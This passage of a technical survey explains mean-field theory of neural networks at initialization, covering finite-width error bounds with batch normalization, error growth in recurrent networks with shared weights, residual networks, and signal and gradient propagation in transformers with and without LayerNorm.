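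The proof by Giovagnini and colleagues replaces the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, starting from the last layer. Because the first two moments match, each replacement causes only a third-order error, of order N^(−3/2), and the errors from the N weights into a neuron add up to order 1/√N. But a layer has N neurons, and a crude count of their joint effect multiplies the error by N³. The proof avoids this factor because the weights in the later layers are already Gaussian. By the exact step, those layers depend on the current one only through the average of φ(h)², to which each neuron contributes a 1/N share.

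The first layer's weights must be Gaussian because its pre-activations are sums over the N₀ input components, and N₀ does not grow with the width. The central limit theorem does not apply, so the shape of the weight distribution still affects the pre-activations at infinite width. For example, suppose an input has a single nonzero component and the first-layer weights are random signs, scaled so that every pre-activation is 1 or −1. In an erf network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the next layer's length is 2·erf(1)² = 1.42, whereas Gaussian pre-activations of the same variance would give 0.93. The biases must also be Gaussian because they do not shrink as the network widens.

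### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts the mean of each neuron's pre-activations over a batch of n inputs and divides by their standard deviation before applying φ. The mean-field state is then an n × n matrix G, whose entry for each pair of inputs is the product of their activations, averaged over neurons. Greg Yang and colleagues found that the infinite-width map has a stable fixed point G*, at which all inputs have the same length and all pairs have the same correlation. For common activation functions this correlation is below 1, so different inputs remain distinct at any depth.

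In a linear network without normalization, the errors of successive layers multiply. Normalization removes any error in the overall size of a neuron's values, and the map then pulls the remaining errors back towards G*. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap Between Mean Field and Finite Width*, state a bound for this case. In layer l, with probability at least 1 − 1/t² up to a constant, all eigenvalues of G lie within a relative error of about

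t · (e^(−αl/2) + ε ln(1/ε)), with ε = n‖G*^(−1/2)‖/√N,

of those of G*. The first term is the memory of the input, which fades with depth. The second depends on the width and the batch size but not on the depth.

The theorem requires Gaussian weights, a width of at least order n², and invertible matrices G* and G⁰ (the matrix for the input). Its main assumption is geometric ergodicity, which means that the probability distribution of the hidden vectors approaches the same limiting distribution with depth for every input, and each layer multiplies the remaining difference by at most 1 − α. The effects of earlier errors then fade with depth, as does the effect of the input. Joudaki and colleagues conjecture this property but do not prove it, and they give no value for α. If α shrank as the width grew, the bound would be much weaker.

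The proof also has a gap. It starts from a layer whose N neurons are independent Gaussian draws with covariance G*, and bounds how much one more layer changes their distribution. This bound, of order n²/N up to a logarithmic factor, can hold only for a single neuron, but the mixing assumption concerns the joint distribution of all N. That distribution changes by an amount that does not vanish at large width, because the added layer contributes its own sampling error to the layer averages. The conclusion is still plausible, because errors near a stable fixed point stay of order 1/√N at any depth, as they do for the length in an erf network.

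Experiments support this conclusion. In linear networks of width 1000 with five inputs and no normalization, the distance between G and G* grew exponentially with depth, but it levelled off with normalization. With ten inputs, Joudaki and colleagues averaged this distance over layers 40 to 600 and found about 2n/√N, or 2/√N per matrix entry, which is 6% at width 1000. They also computed the eigenvalues of G after ten layers of width 500 with 20 inputs and several nonlinear activation functions. All but the largest were spread as random matrix theory predicts for n/N = 0.04, from about 0.64 to 1.44 times their typical value.

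### Weights shared across steps

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step. At infinite width, the predicted lengths are the same as for a network with a new matrix in every layer, but at finite width the error accumulates much sooner in the recurrent network.

Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, studies the linear recurrence hᵗ = W hᵗ⁻¹, where W has independent complex Gaussian entries of variance 1/N. Mean-field theory keeps the length at its starting value. The exact mean over random matrices, relative to that value, is

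N/((t+1)(t+2)) · [Π(1 + j/N) − Π(1 − j/N)],

with both products over j from 0 to t + 1. This equals 1 after one step and 1 + 1/N² after two. For large N, the outcome depends on t/√N. If t is much smaller than √N, the mean length stays at 1. If t = c√N, it approaches (2/c²) sinh(c²/2), and beyond that it grows roughly as (N/t²) exp(t²/(2N)), as long as t is well below N^(2/3). At width 1000, where √N is about 32, the exact formula gives these values.

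| Steps | Mean length, same matrix at every step | Mean length, new matrix at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 63 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 95 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 126 | 150 | 1 |

A random matrix stretches some directions more than others. In a feedforward network, the next matrix stretches different directions most, so the effect partly averages out. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so it amplifies the same directions each time. For example, if an eigenvalue has absolute value 1 + 1/√N, the vector's component along its eigenvector grows by a factor of about e after √N steps.

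The result also partly answers a question Amari left open, whether the one-step law can be applied repeatedly in a recurrent network. In the linear case, it can be applied repeatedly to the mean length as long as the number of steps is far below √N. In feedforward networks without a stable length, the limit is of order N layers. Seleznova's formula describes only the mean, and rare matrices may contribute a large part of it, so the length may grow less in a typical recurrent network.

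The same formula holds for gradients, because backpropagation applies the conjugate transpose of W repeatedly. Seleznova proves that the mean length with real Gaussian weights is at least as large as with complex ones. No theory covers nonlinear recurrences yet, but in her simulations the mean length grew faster in ReLU and leaky ReLU recurrences than in linear ones. When each step used a new matrix, the mean length stayed close to 1 for all three activation functions.

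### Residual connections

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out the mean-field theory for layers with residual connections, which have the form

hˡ = Wˡxˡ⁻¹ + bˡ, xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + Vˡφ(hˡ) + aˡ,

where V and a are a second set of weights and biases with variances σ_v²/N and σ_a². Let p be the mean square of x. The length map becomes

qˡ = σ_w² pˡ⁻¹ + σ_b², pˡ = pˡ⁻¹ + σ_v² E[φ(√qˡ z)²] + σ_a².

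The covariance of two inputs follows the same pair of equations, with E[φ(u)φ(u′)] in place of E[φ²]. Backpropagation multiplies the squared gradient in each layer by

1 + σ_v²σ_w² E[φ′(√qˡ z)²].

This factor is never below 1, so in mean-field theory gradients cannot vanish. For tanh, p grows by nearly σ_v² + σ_a² per layer, so the neurons increasingly saturate and E[φ′²] falls as 1/√l. The squared gradient then grows as exp(A√L) to leading order, rather than exponentially in L. With σ_v = σ_w = 1 and σ_a = 0, A is about 1.06. The correlation of two inputs approaches its fixed value only as a power of the depth, with an exponent between 0.36 and 0.5.

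In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies p by about 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. At σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5 this factor is 2.27, so p grows by a factor of about 10³⁶ over a hundred layers. The simulations by Yang and Schoenholz overflowed at around that depth.

Residual connections also reduce the fluctuations, because each layer adds to the vector instead of redrawing it. Once a residual tanh network is saturated, every φ(h)² is close to 1, so each layer adds an almost exactly Gaussian vector of fixed variance. The sum of these vectors is also Gaussian, so its mean square has a relative variance of about 2/N at any depth, no more than a single layer produces.

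For ReLU without biases, write s = σ_v²σ_w²/2. Each layer then adds a relative variance of

(4s + 7s²) / (N(1+s)²)

to the length. At σ_v = σ_w = 1 this is 1.7/N, a third of the value without residual connections, but it still adds up in proportion to L/N. If one shrinks the added term with depth so that s = 1/L, the total after L layers is only about 4/N.

Yang and Schoenholz compared their recursions with 20 random tanh networks of width 1000 and 200 layers, and the lengths and correlations closely followed the predicted curves. So did the gradients in 25 networks of width 250 and 50 layers. The theory predicts equal gradient growth at equal σ_w²L, where L is the depth. When they trained tanh networks on MNIST, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy fell with depth as about 145/L. Rules that set the weight variance without regard to depth, such as those of Glorot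 and Bengio or of Kaiming He and colleagues, are therefore not optimal for these networks.

### Transformers with and without normalization

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each with its own vector. For images, the tokens are small patches. Each block has an attention layer that mixes the vectors of different tokens and a small fully connected network that acts on each token separately. Both have residual connections. Before each layer, most transformers apply LayerNorm, which rescales every token's vector to a mean square of 1. Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with tanh(αh) or erf(αh), applied to each component.

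Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, derives the mean-field recursions for both designs. The derivation assumes that all tokens have the same length q and all pairs the same covariance q₁₂, and that attention weights all tokens equally. Write q̃ and q̃₁₂ for the two quantities after LayerNorm or its replacement. Then

- attention adds σ_A² q̃₁₂ to both q and q₁₂;
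- the fully connected network adds ½σ_M² q̃ to q, and ½σ_M² q̃ κ(q̃₁₂/q̃) to q₁₂.

Here κ is the correlation map of ReLU, and σ_A² and σ_M² are each the product of two weight variances. Attention adds q̃₁₂ rather than q̃ because it averages over many tokens, which leaves only what the tokens have in common.

In the simplest version of the theory, attention leaves the mean squared gradient unchanged and the fully connected network multiplies it by

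1 + ½σ_M² g,

where g is 1/q with LayerNorm and E[φ′(√q z)²] with an elementwise function φ. In both designs q grows in proportion to depth. With LayerNorm g then falls as 1/l, and the gradient grows only as a power of the depth. With tanh or erf, g falls as 1/√l, which leads to the same exp(constant · √L) growth as in the tanh networks of Yang and Schoenholz. For the standard initial weights of a common image transformer, σ_A ≈ 0.31 and σ_M ≈ 0.61, the power is 2/3. Between the last block and block 16 of a 128-block network, the recursions give a growth of about 4 with LayerNorm and roughly 60 with erf(h).

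Alekseev compared predicted gradient growth with measurements from an image transformer of width 768 with 128 blocks, using 120 small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. In the middle and deep blocks, theory and measurement typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. Agreement was worst for large attention weights, even though the comparison used an extended recursion that includes a correlation between tokens. The simplest recursion omits this correlation, which is no longer small when attention weights are large. The early blocks are harder to predict because real image patches differ in length and similarity, and these differences fade with depth.

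Each measured value is an average over eight random initializations, so the comparison tests the mean gradient. It does not show how much the gradient of a single transformer differs from that mean, and in deep fully connected networks this difference is the larger part of the error.

In training runs on CIFAR-100, deeper transformers with erf(αh) learned more slowly, and beyond some depth they failed to train. A smaller initial α allowed deeper networks to train, but α = 0.1 slowed learning. Transformers with LayerNorm learned at about the same rate at all tested depths. Alekseev ran each setting only once, so the runs show the trend but not the exact depth at which training fails.
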